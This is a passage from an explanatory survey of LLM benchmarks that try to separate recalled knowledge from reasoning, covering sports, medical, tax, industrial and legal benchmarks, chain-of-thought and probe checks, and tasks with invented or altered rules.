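| Source | Five older question sets | Wikipedia | Topics proposed by coaches |
| Wording | Adapted from existing questions | Templates and handwriting | Handwriting |
| Sports | Whatever the older sets covered | 35 | 6 |
| Correct options | One of two or four | One of four | One to four of four |
| Questions tested | 2,000 | 2,243 | 980 |

GPT-4 averaged 75% on Level 2 and 47% on Level 3. Scenarios may well be harder for it than rules, but a Level 3 answer also gets no credit unless the chosen options match the key exactly. The levels also differ in the sports they cover and in how likely the model is to have read the answers somewhere. A cleaner test would use sets of three questions in the same format, with a fact, a rule and a scenario question all about one rule, like the earlier offside questions. With enough such sets, a difference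 between the levels would be much easier to attribute to the kind of thinking they require.

### SPORTU and SportR

Several of SportQA's designers took a step in this direction with a second benchmark, SPORTU. Xia, Yang and colleagues acknowledge in *SPORTU* (2025) that SportQA's Level 3 mixes questions about rules, strategy and scenarios without labelling them. For SPORTU's text part, they selected 900 questions at random from five sports, and experts sorted them into those three types. They defined a scenario question as one that gives a specific context or an interaction between players. When a question fitted more than one type, the experts chose its main focus.

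The example of a rule question asks how a volleyball player can commit a fault, and all four options are correct. It doesn't describe a specific match or player, so it would fit poorly in a level devoted to scenarios. One scenario question describes a football referee who awards a penalty for handball but shows no card, and asks why. The answer marked correct is that the defender did not handle the ball deliberately.

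Comparing question types within SPORTU is safer than comparing levels within SportQA, because the questions share a format and cover the same five sports. Xia and colleagues conclude that models still struggle with scenario-based reasoning. Overall, the four models scored between 61% and 71%, and GPT-4o scored highest. Xia and colleagues contrast these results with expert scores above 90%, but the expert scores come from SportQA's Level 3 test, not these 900 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

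Unlike SportQA, SPORTU also includes a human-written explanation of why each option is right or wrong. Comparing a model's explanation with the human one might show whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning, but this is hard to do automatically. Xia and colleagues had four language models grade the same set of GPT-4o explanations, and the average grades ranged from 3.4 to 4.4. On the video questions, where people also rated the explanations, the automatic measure that agreed best with their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41. A good explanation also doesn't prove how the model reached its answer, since a model can justify a lucky guess afterwards.

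The video part has 12,048 questions about 1,701 slow-motion clips from seven sports. Its levels depend on how much knowledge of sport a question requires:

- Easy questions need only common sense, such as which sport the clip shows or how many players are visible.
- Medium questions need some knowledge of the sport, such as which team is attacking.
- Hard questions require applying detailed rules, for example to say what foul a player has committed.

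Several questions can be about the same clip, so this design removes some of the differences in source that complicate SportQA. Scores fell at the hard level. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy at 70.9% but scored only 44.1% on the hard questions. GPT-4o scored highest on those, at 57.8%.

But a hard question about a foul tests visual perception as well as knowledge of the rules. Xia and colleagues gave the GPT and Claude models ten still frames from each clip, while the Gemini models received the whole video. A trip or a handball can be over in a moment, and a model that doesn't see the contact can't identify the foul, however well it knows the rules. The most common errors came from misunderstanding the question. When asked why the action in a clip was a foul, models often replied that there was no foul. They could have missed the contact, misjudged the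 rule, or ignored the question's premise that a foul had occurred.

*SportR*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, addresses this ambiguity by distinguishing three abilities: noticing visual details, applying abstract rules, and connecting a rule to particular evidence in the picture. According to its dataset page, it contains 4,789 images and 2,052 video clips from basketball, football, American football, badminton and table tennis. People wrote 6,841 step-by-step rationales, which matches the total number of images and clips, and drew boxes to mark parts of the picture.

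SportR's questions are progressive, which can help to locate a failure. If a model correctly says that a defender's arm touched the ball but then decides that no offence took place, the problem probably lies in its knowledge of the rule or in how it applies the rule. If it misses the contact, its final answer reveals little about its knowledge of the handball rule. The questions and annotations are openly available, though, so future models may be trained on the answers even without the footage, which researchers have to request.

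Designers can also report results for different kinds of question side by side instead of ranking them by level. *Let's Play Across Cultures* (2025) reports separate results for four categories of question in CultSportQA, a multilingual sports benchmark. It also breaks performance down by continent, which can reveal gaps in knowledge that a single score for facts or rules would not show.

### SportQA's questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

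SportQA's hardest material has been reused in a general reasoning test. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, included a sports task of 986 statements that a model had to judge plausible or implausible. A typical implausible statement says that Tom Brady, an American football player, threw a touchdown in the final of football's Champions League. A model can reject it by recognising that the athlete and the event belong to different sports. By mid-2024, Yang and colleagues had recorded scores as high as 95.4% on this task.

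BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks from the collection, had the same problem. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) note in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models had scored above 90% on it. Eight of its tasks had only two possible answers, and some allowed shortcuts. In a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, the answer was a triangle whenever the commands included exactly three straight lines. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaced every task with a harder one that tests similar abilities.

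The sports task used 200 of SportQA's 1,723 multi-hop items and none of its single-hop items, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was correct. Together, these choices mean that blind guessing is very unlikely to succeed and that matching names to sports is no longer enough.

Kazemi and colleagues revised their tasks until two reference models both scored below 70%. Yang and colleagues had already tested one of these models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on SportQA, where it scored below 40% on the easy multi-hop items and below 23% on the hard ones. The sports questions therefore already met the target for that model, which made them a convenient choice.

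In the 2025 paper, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% across the benchmark, and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst tasks. If a model scores 90% on one task and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the harmonic mean is 18%. By the ordinary average, the best results for the two types of model were 23.9% and 54.2%. The sports questions are only one of the benchmark's 23 tasks, so neither average shows how well a model handled them.

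Low scores on the sports task would also be ambiguous, because they could reflect the difficulty of long chains of reasoning, but strict scoring and faulty answer keys lower scores too. A model that knows how many basketball players are on court would get no credit for the item about the 13-player team, even if it answered every other part correctly.

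## Labelling questions by the kind of thinking they require

SportQA uses its own levels, designed for sport. Benchmarks in medicine, tax and engineering often take theirs from education research, which has had a standard list of kinds of thinking since the 1950s. These borrowed levels are more clearly defined, but someone still has to assign each question to a level.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy classifies what students should be able to do by the end of a course. The American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published it in 1956 with six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. In 2001 Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl published a revision that replaced the nouns with verbs and moved synthesis, now called creating, to the top. The offside rule could give rise to a task at each of the revised levels:

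- **Remembering:** give the year in which the required number of opponents fell to two.
- **Understanding:** explain why standing in an offside position is not an offence.
- **Applying:** decide whether Red 9 was offside.
- **Analysing:** pick out the details of that attack that affect the decision.
- **Evaluating:** judge whether a proposed change to the rule would make referees' decisions more consistent.
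- **Creating:** draft a better rule.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, borrow the taxonomy because they think most medical benchmarks test only one kind of ability. Exam-style benchmarks mainly test basic knowledge, while a few others test diagnosis directly. They also see a parallel with medical training, in which students first learn from textbooks, then handle simple cases as interns, and finally diagnose and treat patients as residents.

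Labels for the kind of thinking a question requires fit people better than models. A doctor who can diagnose a patient has almost certainly learned the anatomy first. A language model is trained on textbooks, case reports and solved exams together, and it may reproduce a diagnosis from a case report without working it out.

### A medical benchmark with three levels

Zhou and colleagues wanted their levels to differ only in the thinking they require, so they tried to cover the same medical knowledge at every level and to put all the scores on one scale.

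The lowest level, knowledge grasp, has 3,611 multiple-choice questions from two existing sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. For the middle level, knowledge application, they turned each of these into six new questions, two of each of three types. GPT-4o wrote the new statements and wrong options, and three doctors who checked its work found errors in less than 5%. The offside question about the year 1925 shows what the three types involve:

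- **Statement validation:** "The number fell from three to two in 1925. True or false?"
- **Multi-step rectification:** "Is 1907 the right answer? If not, which of the other options is?"
- **Answer existence:** "Is the right answer among these options?" In one version it is, and in the other a wrong year has replaced it.

The highest level, scenario-based problem solving, uses 2,176 hospital admission records. A program listed the diseases mentioned in the lower-level questions, and Zhou and colleagues kept only records whose main diagnosis was on that list. These records cover 42 diseases. The model orders examinations, receives the results and then names the disease.

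To make the levels comparable, Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of guessing by solving the earlier guessing formula for the share of questions the model knows. For an accuracy *s* and a chance level *c*, that share is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Scores still fell steeply from level to level:

| Model | Knowledge grasp | Application | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 62.3% | 39.0% | 17.8% |
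| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 49.3% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 42.4% | 19.4% |

These models are now old, but the reasons for the drops matter for any benchmark of this design. The middle level is the weakest part of the design. Anyone who remembers the date 1925 can answer all three versions of the offside question, so rewording a recall question in these ways does not turn it into an application question.

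The drop at the middle level also came mostly from one type of question, answer existence, on which DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.3%, barely better than guessing. The model scored 53.7% on statements. On rectification it scored 67.4%, less than five points below its score on the original questions. Rectification had the smallest drop, although it is the only type with two explicit steps.

Much of the drop at the scenario level comes from the scoring rule. A wrong diagnosis scores zero. A correct one scores the fraction of the examinations in the patient's record that the model ordered, so a model that names the right disease after ordering three of ten gets 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease in 53.6% of cases but ordered only about 30% of the examinations, which brought its score down to 19.4%.

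Zhou and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that missing a crucial examination can do more harm than ordering an unnecessary one. That is a good reason to care about examinations, but the rule penalises a model that reaches the right diagnosis with fewer tests than the hospital ran. The prompts also differed, with five solved examples at the two lower levels and none at the highest.

Models with extra medical training gained up to 15% on the two lower levels over the general models they were built from, but made no significant gains on scenarios. This suggests that the scenario level measures something besides medical knowledge, though it may simply be the ability to order tests over several turns of conversation.

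Zhou and colleagues also had four licensed clinicians answer 100 of the questions. The clinicians' accuracy was 68.8% at the lowest level, 54.2% at the middle one and 23.5% at the highest, and they rated the higher levels as more difficult. This is evidence that people find the higher levels harder too, but it doesn't confirm that the levels require different kinds of thinking, because an awkward format can also make a question hard.

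### Whether the levels have an order

Bloom's levels run from simple to complex, which may not be the same as from easy to hard. The two orders appear to match in *TaxPraBen*, a benchmark for Chinese tax practice. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use three levels based on the taxonomy (memorisation, understanding and application) and report that application is the hardest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model, Baidu's ERNIE-3.5, scored 0.667 on memorisation, 0.599 on understanding and 0.475 on application.

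The memorisation score of 0.667 and the application score of 0.475 measure different things. Memorisation consists of a single task, reciting tax law, which a program scores by how similar the model's text is to the original. Application covers ten tasks, and its score averages similarity scores with accuracy and exact-match scores. Some of those tasks, such as calculating a tax bill, give credit only for an exact match. When ERNIE-3.5 saw one solved example, its understanding score rose to 0.633 and its memorisation score fell to 0.619, so the order of these two lower levels depended on the prompt.

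In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort 43,282 questions about seven industries into levels called memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application. They treat the levels as types of demand and do not rank them, arguing that a question's difficulty for a model depends on the particular knowledge it tests.

Their design allows a better comparison than most. A language model wrote one question per level from each of 12,151 source passages, and 9,554 passages still had all four questions after quality checks. The formats differ, however. Memory and comprehension questions have one correct option, reasoning questions are multiple-select with all-or-nothing scoring, and application questions need a written answer, which another model grades. To separate these effects from the levels, Wang and colleagues converted a sample of 350 questions per level into a single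 format, and another sample into a different one. These are the average scores:

| Format and scoring | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formats | 70.4% | 77.9% | 50.7% | 68.6% |
| All single-choice | 74.0% | 80.5% | 69.5% | – |
| All written, partial credit | 48.2% | 56.1% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| All written, all-or-nothing | 21.9% | 14.0% | 5.9% | – |

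The blank cells mark formats in which only one or two models answered the application questions. Both models that tried them in single-choice form scored above 97%, so the correct option was probably easy to spot. The high application score for written answers depended heavily on the grader. When GPT-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model, graded the same answers, the average fell from 71.5% to 55.3%, slightly below the score for comprehension questions.

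Whether models score higher on memory or comprehension questions depends on the scoring rule. Memory questions can be hard partly because some require a specific value reported in a source, and models did worse on these than on any type of comprehension or reasoning question in the single-choice sample. Reasoning scores are lower than comprehension scores in every row, and this held for 51 of the 52 comparisons of individual models in the converted samples. The evidence therefore supports ranking reasoning as harder than comprehension, but it doesn't support a ranking of all four levels. Scoring in the original formats also exaggerates the gap, since reasoning was 27 points behind comprehension there but only 11 points behind in the single-choice sample.

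*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026), by contrast, ties Bloom's levels to difficulty from the start. Its system, FLAME, uses one language model to write questions from textbook chapters and another to check them. The instructions allow only easy questions at the lower Bloom levels and only medium or hard questions at the higher ones. In early trials, most of the easy and medium questions were too straightforward to separate models, so the finished benchmarks contain only hard questions, at the levels from applying to creating.

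This pairing is an instruction to question writers, not a finding about questions. It rules out hard recall questions, like the one about the hummingbird's tendons, and easy application questions, like the one about the bicycle on the smooth road. If FLAME's higher levels proved harder than its lower ones, the pairing alone could explain the difference.

FLAME's way of writing questions is a better safeguard against mislabelling. The model first constructs a chain of steps, each using a concept from the chapter to get from one intermediate result to the next, and then writes a question that the chain solves. This shows that the question has a multi-step solution, although a test-taker may still find a shorter one.

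### How reliable the labels are

Most designers have no such chain of steps to inspect, and many now have a language model assign the labels. GPT-4o labelled each of the 32,603 French medical exam questions in *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) as "understanding" or "reasoning". A manual review of 858 questions found that 8.4% clearly had the wrong label. The rate of disagreement may be higher, because that figure leaves out borderline cases.

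The labels closely match whether a question includes a clinical scenario. According to Bazoge's counts, about 87% of the reasoning questions include one, compared with 23% of the understanding questions. Clinical scenarios often do call for reasoning, but a labeller who checked only for a scenario would reproduce most of these labels.

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, measured how far this kind of cue can go. They started with MedXpertQA, a set of 2,460 medical questions that experts had labelled as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the labels, and tested it on 100 questions that it had not seen, half of each kind. Three results on such questions matter here:

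- The trained classifier agreed with the expert labels on 81%.
- A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently agreed on 79%.
- A formula that knew only the number of words in each question agreed on 72%.

Since guessing would get 50%, word count alone achieves about 70% of the classifier's improvement over guessing. The formula is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a question with *w* words is a reasoning question as

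1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bw*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the training data. With one input, this amounts to choosing a cut-off length and calling every longer question reasoning.

This is partly because a question that requires combining several facts has to supply some of them. One of the reasoning questions asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who fell ill while repairing a neighbour's tractor and is wheezing and sweating, with contracted pupils. The signs suggest poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, which doctors treat with atropine. The question could not be much shorter without revealing that the mechanic was poisoned.

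But the result also means that question length may explain part of the gap between "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores. A model could get a long question wrong because it misses a relevant detail or uses an irrelevant one. Adding three sentences of match commentary before the question about 1925 would make it longer without making it a reasoning question. A fair comparison would match the two groups for length, or add irrelevant details to recall questions to measure how much length alone lowers the score.

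A more basic problem is that the medical expert disagreed with 21% of the existing labels, and a classifier trained on those labels cannot be much more trustworthy than the labels themselves. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the task is subjective and aim only for a practical division.

They then applied the classifier to other medical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% of the questions across 11 benchmarks were reasoning-heavy. On 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, it agreed with an expert 85% of the time, which suggests that it works reasonably well on new material. The exact share is less certain. If the classifier mislabelled 19% of each kind of question and the true share of reasoning questions were *t*, it would report

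0.81*t* + 0.19(1 − *t*)

Setting this equal to 32.8% gives a true share of about 22%. The real error rates may differ between the two kinds of question, but the calculation shows that a classifier with 81% accuracy can substantially misestimate a proportion. Either figure supports their main point that benchmarks widely used to test medical reasoning consist mostly of questions that test knowledge.

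### Chain of thought as a check

One way to check the labels without relying on anyone's opinion is to compare a model's scores with and without chain of thought. Writing out intermediate steps should help on questions that need them but make little difference on questions that need only a stored fact.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

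The same check casts doubt on how people classify MMLU-Pro, the ten-option successor to MMLU. Its designers meant a larger share of its 12,032 questions to require reasoning than in MMLU, and IndustrialKnowEval lists it under reasoning. But Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helped only on its mathematical parts. The other questions may test recall with more wrong options to rule out, or they may require a kind of reasoning that writing out the steps doesn't improve.

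Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions are explicitly multi-hop. They conclude that it mainly helps models carry out calculations and other symbolic steps. A lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that a question tests only recall.

An improvement is not conclusive either. When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step, its score rose from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. Under the check, the reasoning-heavy questions should have shown the larger gain. Many of the labels could be wrong, or writing about a topic may help a model recall facts about it.

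Later evidence is more favourable. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from IndustrialKnowEval's) compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks. Chain of thought raised the average reasoning score of 14 models, with a median gain of 3.6 points across all 16. Knowledge scores rose for nine models, and the median change was only 0.1 points. However, eight of the 20 results that make up the reasoning score come from mathematics tests, where Sprague and colleagues would expect a gain anyway.

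IndustrialKnowEval provides little further evidence. It reports that chain of thought raised scores by an average of 2.8 points on reasoning questions and 0.6 on application questions, but it did not test the method on the memory questions. On English aerospace questions, chain of thought lowered reasoning scores by 2.9 points. A gain from chain of thought is good evidence that a question involves calculation, but it does not reliably sort the kinds of question that make up most medical, legal or sports benchmarks.

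### Activity inside the model

A second check uses the model's internal state before it answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the correct option from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If the probe succeeds, that hidden state already contains information about the answer in an easily readable form.

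One study tested a probe on three language models, comparing two benchmarks that mainly require recall, SciQ (school science) and BioMixQA (biomedicine), with two that mainly require reasoning, LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). For two of the models, the probe did little better on the reasoning benchmarks than always choosing the most common answer. For the third, Qwen2.5-7B, it beat that baseline by 69 points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA.

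The models had received different prompts for the two kinds of benchmark, which could have caused the difference, so Wang and colleagues ran every benchmark with both prompts. On average, the answers to the recall questions were still easier to read.

Difficulty is another possible explanation, because a probe is unlikely to find an answer that the model does not have. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 95% of the SciQ questions correctly, so the probe's large lead there is not surprising. BioMixQA and MathQA are a fairer comparison because the model scored similarly on them without chain of thought (39.9% and 38.6%), yet the probe's advantage was twice as large on BioMixQA. With chain of thought, the model's MathQA score rose to 83.3%, as expected if it could solve most of the problems but had not yet worked out the answers when it finished reading them.

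Other internal measurements were less informative. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between recall and reasoning benchmarks in the number of near-zero values in the lower layers. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt considerably changed the ranking of the benchmarks on this measure. They describe their findings as associations because they did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed. The probe results are for four whole benchmarks, so they cannot confirm the label of any single question.

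Models' ratings of their own work are easier to collect but less direct evidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate their effort, ability and confidence, among other things, after each task. Effort ratings best predicted failure on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were better predictors on recall tasks. The pattern was not consistent across subject areas, and a model's effort rating may not describe its internal processing.

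Wang and colleagues also ran a test that helps explain the low scores on the medical benchmark's answer-existence questions. They replaced the correct option in SciQ and MathQA questions with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, by a median of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The larger drop also occurred on SciQ's recall questions, so DeepSeek-V3's 6.3% on answer existence probably reflects its reliance on seeing the right option more than its ability to apply medical knowledge.

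## Knowing a rule and being able to apply it

With labels, chain of thought and probes, someone still has to infer what a question requires. A designer can directly control whether a question requires knowing the rule by including the rule in the prompt or leaving it out. If a model gets a case wrong when the prompt contains the full rule, it didn't fail because it lacked the rule.

Knowing a rule can mean several things, which the attack by Red 9 helps to separate:

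- **Stating it:** saying when an offside position becomes an offence.
- **Recognising that it is relevant:** seeing that Red 8's header raises a question of offside, although the throw-in did not.
- **Applying it when supplied:** deciding the case with the text of the law in the prompt.
- **Applying it from memory:** deciding the case without the text.

A scenario question normally tests only whether the model can apply a rule from memory. A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the rule, did not see that it was relevant, or could not work through it. A correct answer doesn't require being able to state the rule, since many football fans can spot an offside but couldn't explain the law.

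### LegalBench

LegalBench, a set of 162 tasks that deal mostly with American law, tests several of these abilities separately. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, drew the tasks from 36 sources, with lawyers and legal scholars writing many of them. They organised part of the benchmark around IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a scheme that American law students are expected to follow in exams. Their example is a company that sells mainly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and owns a factory in Florida:

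1. **Issue:** A court needs to know the company's principal place of business.
2. **Rule:** The Supreme Court has held that this is where the company's senior officers direct its activities.
3. **Application:** The chief executive and the board are senior officers, and they work in California.
4. **Conclusion:** The principal place of business is California.

Most issue-spotting tasks ask whether a post on a legal advice forum raises a particular kind of legal problem. Rule-recall tasks ask for the law itself. One question asks for the four requirements for certifying a class action, a single lawsuit that covers a group of people. The answer is numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy.

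In conclusion tasks, the prompt includes the rule, and the model has to give the outcome of a case. In one task, the rule is that the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of movable goods, while the common law covers contracts for services and real estate. The model has to say which governs Alice's sale of a bike to Bob for $50.

Application tasks use the same cases but ask for an explanation, which a person with legal training grades for correctness and analysis. An explanation is correct if it has no errors in the rule, facts, outcome, logic or arithmetic. It contains analysis if it states the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts of the bike sale and then names the Code is correct, but it contains no analysis unless it also states that a bike is a good.

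These are the average scores, in per cent, of the three commercial models in the study:

| Model | Issue | Rule recall | Conclusion | Explanation correct | Explanation has analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude-1 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

All three models are long out of date, but the table still illustrates a limit of the design. GPT-4 scored 31 points higher on conclusions than on rule recall, but this doesn't show that it applied rules better than it remembered them, because the two groups of tasks involve different rules. Rule recall includes citizenship requirements in various countries and ethics guidance for New York judges, while many of the conclusion tasks use rules that every American law student learns. Random guessing would also score about 50% on most conclusion tasks.

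Comparing conclusions with explanations is safer because the cases come from the same tasks. Explanations were correct less often than conclusions, by 8 to 20 points. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) had already noticed this gap in a proposal for the benchmark, where application scores were almost always well below conclusion scores on the same task. Some of the gap is due to strict grading, since one error makes a whole explanation incorrect.

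An average can also hide which part of a rule a model struggles to apply. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that its content is true. GPT-4 correctly answered 97% of the standard hearsay cases, but only 45% of the cases that failed the last condition, where the statement was offered for some other purpose and so was not hearsay. There were only 20 of those cases, which gives a standard error of 11 points, but the score is no better than guessing.

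LegalBench never tests the four IRAC steps in sequence on the same case. For example, a forum post that tests issue-spotting has no matching questions about the rule or the outcome, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge. Separate scores for each step therefore can't show how often a model would solve a whole problem. A model that gets 90% of the items right at each of three steps can solve 90% of whole problems if it always fails on the same cases, but only 70% if its failures never overlap.

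A benchmark can avoid this problem by having the model write a complete legal document and grading its parts. *ChJGBench* (2026) does this with Chinese court judgments. Models generally identified the disputed issues but had trouble basing their rulings on the right legal provisions, especially in civil and administrative cases.

### Six tasks from one rule

Six of LegalBench's tasks use the same rule, diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear certain disputes that arise under state law. No plaintiff may come from the same state as any defendant, and the amount in dispute must be more than $75,000. To reach that amount, a plaintiff may add together several claims against one defendant, but not claims against different defendants, and two plaintiffs can't combine their claims.

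The tasks become harder as the designers add people and claims:

| Task | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Claims against each defendant | Pairs of states to compare | Sums to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In one case from the fifth task, Charlotte from Oregon and Mia from Virginia each bring two claims against Elijah from Tennessee, one for $57,000 and one for $20,000. The court has jurisdiction because neither plaintiff shares a state with Elijah and each plaintiff's claims add up to $77,000. It would not have jurisdiction if the $20,000 claims were against somebody else.

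A program generates the names, states and amounts, so the designers can produce new cases. Guha and colleagues say that first-year law students should get them all right. In the 2022 proposal, the best of five models, a version of GPT-3, had an average F1 score of 0.74 across the six tasks, compared with 0.36 for always giving the more common answer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false answers.

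In 2023, models' explanations still contained basic mistakes, such as the claim that $50,000 is more than $75,000. The explanations were much better on the first diversity task than on a task about successor liability, which involves finding several exceptions in a complicated sale of a business.

A model can correctly answer "no" while misapplying the rule. In a case that *Chain of Logic* (2024) reprints, James from Arizona sues Lucas from Arizona for $64,000. The case fails both requirements for diversity jurisdiction, since the parties are from the same state and the amount is too small, so a model that misjudges one of them can still get the answer right. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake on a case in which Sophia from Nebraska sued Ava from Washington for $34,000. It correctly said there was no jurisdiction because the amount was too small, but it also said the parties were not diverse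 because they came from different states, which reverses the rule.

Guha and colleagues' wording of the rule covers the states and the $75,000 threshold but does not mention adding claims together. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), which adapted the official prompts, uses the same short wording even for the fifth and sixth tasks. Unless solved examples make up for the omission, a model has to recall part of a rule that the prompt appears to supply.

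### The same case with and without the rule

A more direct way to separate knowledge from application is to ask about the same case twice, once with the rule in the prompt and once without it. Suppose a model decides 100 cases in this way, in separate conversations, and gets 60 right without the rule and 85 right with it. On the simplest reading, the results divide as follows:

- The model can decide 60 cases from memory.
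- It misses 25 because it lacks the rule, since it gets them right once it has the text.
- It misses 15 because it cannot apply the rule, even with the text.

This reading depends on four assumptions: the text contains everything the cases require, which is doubtful for the diversity prompts; correct answers are not guesses; the text never turns a right answer into a wrong one; and the text gives the model only the content of the rule, with no hint that the rule is relevant.

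Guessing makes a large difference if the questions are yes-or-no. With a chance level of 50%, the earlier correction for guessing turns 60% into 20% and 85% into 70%. Of 100 cases, the model then knows enough to decide 20 from memory, lacks the rule in 50, and fails to apply it in 30. The correction doubles the estimate of failed application, although the raw scores are the same.

The totals also hide changes in both directions. If the text causes the model to miss ten cases that it would otherwise have got right, it must have helped on 35 others to produce the same totals. The model then gets only five cases wrong both times, not 15. A tester should therefore report how each case changed as well as the two averages.

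A third prompt can control for the hint by naming the rule without saying what it requires, so the model knows which rule is relevant but has to remember its content. The tester can also ask the model to state the rule. If the model states it correctly, fails the case from memory and solves the case when given the rule's text, it knew the rule but did not use it.

Guha and colleagues tested part of this design on GPT-3.5 by comparing prompts that named a rule with prompts that described it. The description clearly helped on the bike-sale task, a trademark task, and the second and fourth diversity tasks. On other tasks it made little difference or lowered the score. They suggest that some cases were too hard even with the rule, and that some rules were so common in the training data that the name was enough. The two diversity tasks that improved have extra parties but no claims to add up,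 so the missing part about adding claims may have mattered less there.

### Invented rules

With a real rule, nobody can be sure what a model already knows. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, reduced this problem by writing 125 rules that were meant to be absent from ordinary training data. They adapted many of them from existing ciphers, puzzles and mathematical operations, then wrote ten questions for each rule. They also tested models without the rules, which makes the benchmark a large version of the comparison above. These are GPT-4o's scores:

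| Category | With the rule | Question only | Three solved examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematical operations | 86.0% | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| Logic | 52.4% | 27.2% | 43.2% |
| Ciphers | 42.8% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Puzzles | 16.8% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Fictional worlds | 92.0% | 9.2% | 60.4% |
| Overall | 58.0% | 12.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-4o scored low without the rules, which is good evidence that it could not answer most questions from memory. Its 86% on new operations therefore shows that it could read an unfamiliar definition and calculate with it. On puzzles, supplying the rule added only four points, which could be chance with 250 questions, so missing knowledge explains very little of its failure on them.

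One puzzle asks for the smallest number of steps from HEAD to TALE, changing one letter at a time and forming a word at each step. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B reached TEAL correctly, then went straight to TALE, which changes three letters. The model broke the one-letter rule even though the rule is easy to understand and was in the prompt.

A model is more likely to remember the rules of the fictional worlds than those in the other categories, because the worlds come from existing films, games and television series. In one question about *Attack on Titan*, the correct answer for the best way to preserve food is a very cold substance called Iceburst Stone. Without the background text, GPT-4o gave the real-world answer to 81.6% of the questions in this category. It may still have known these worlds, because a question alone may not reveal which world it is about.

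OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall score in the original tests, at 72.9%. All the scores here date from 2024, so they don't show what newer models can do.

### Familiar rules with one change

Another approach is to change a rule that models know well, so that relying on memory leads to the wrong answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* for 11 tasks, which they call counterfactual because they depart from the usual conditions. One was addition in base 9, where 15 + 26 is 42 because five and six make eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. In ordinary arithmetic, the answer would be 41.

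A model might fail such a task simply because it misread the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to check that the model had understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the altered rules, as its scores with chain of thought show:

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check under the altered rule |
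|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output, counting list positions from 0 or 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | 100.0% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
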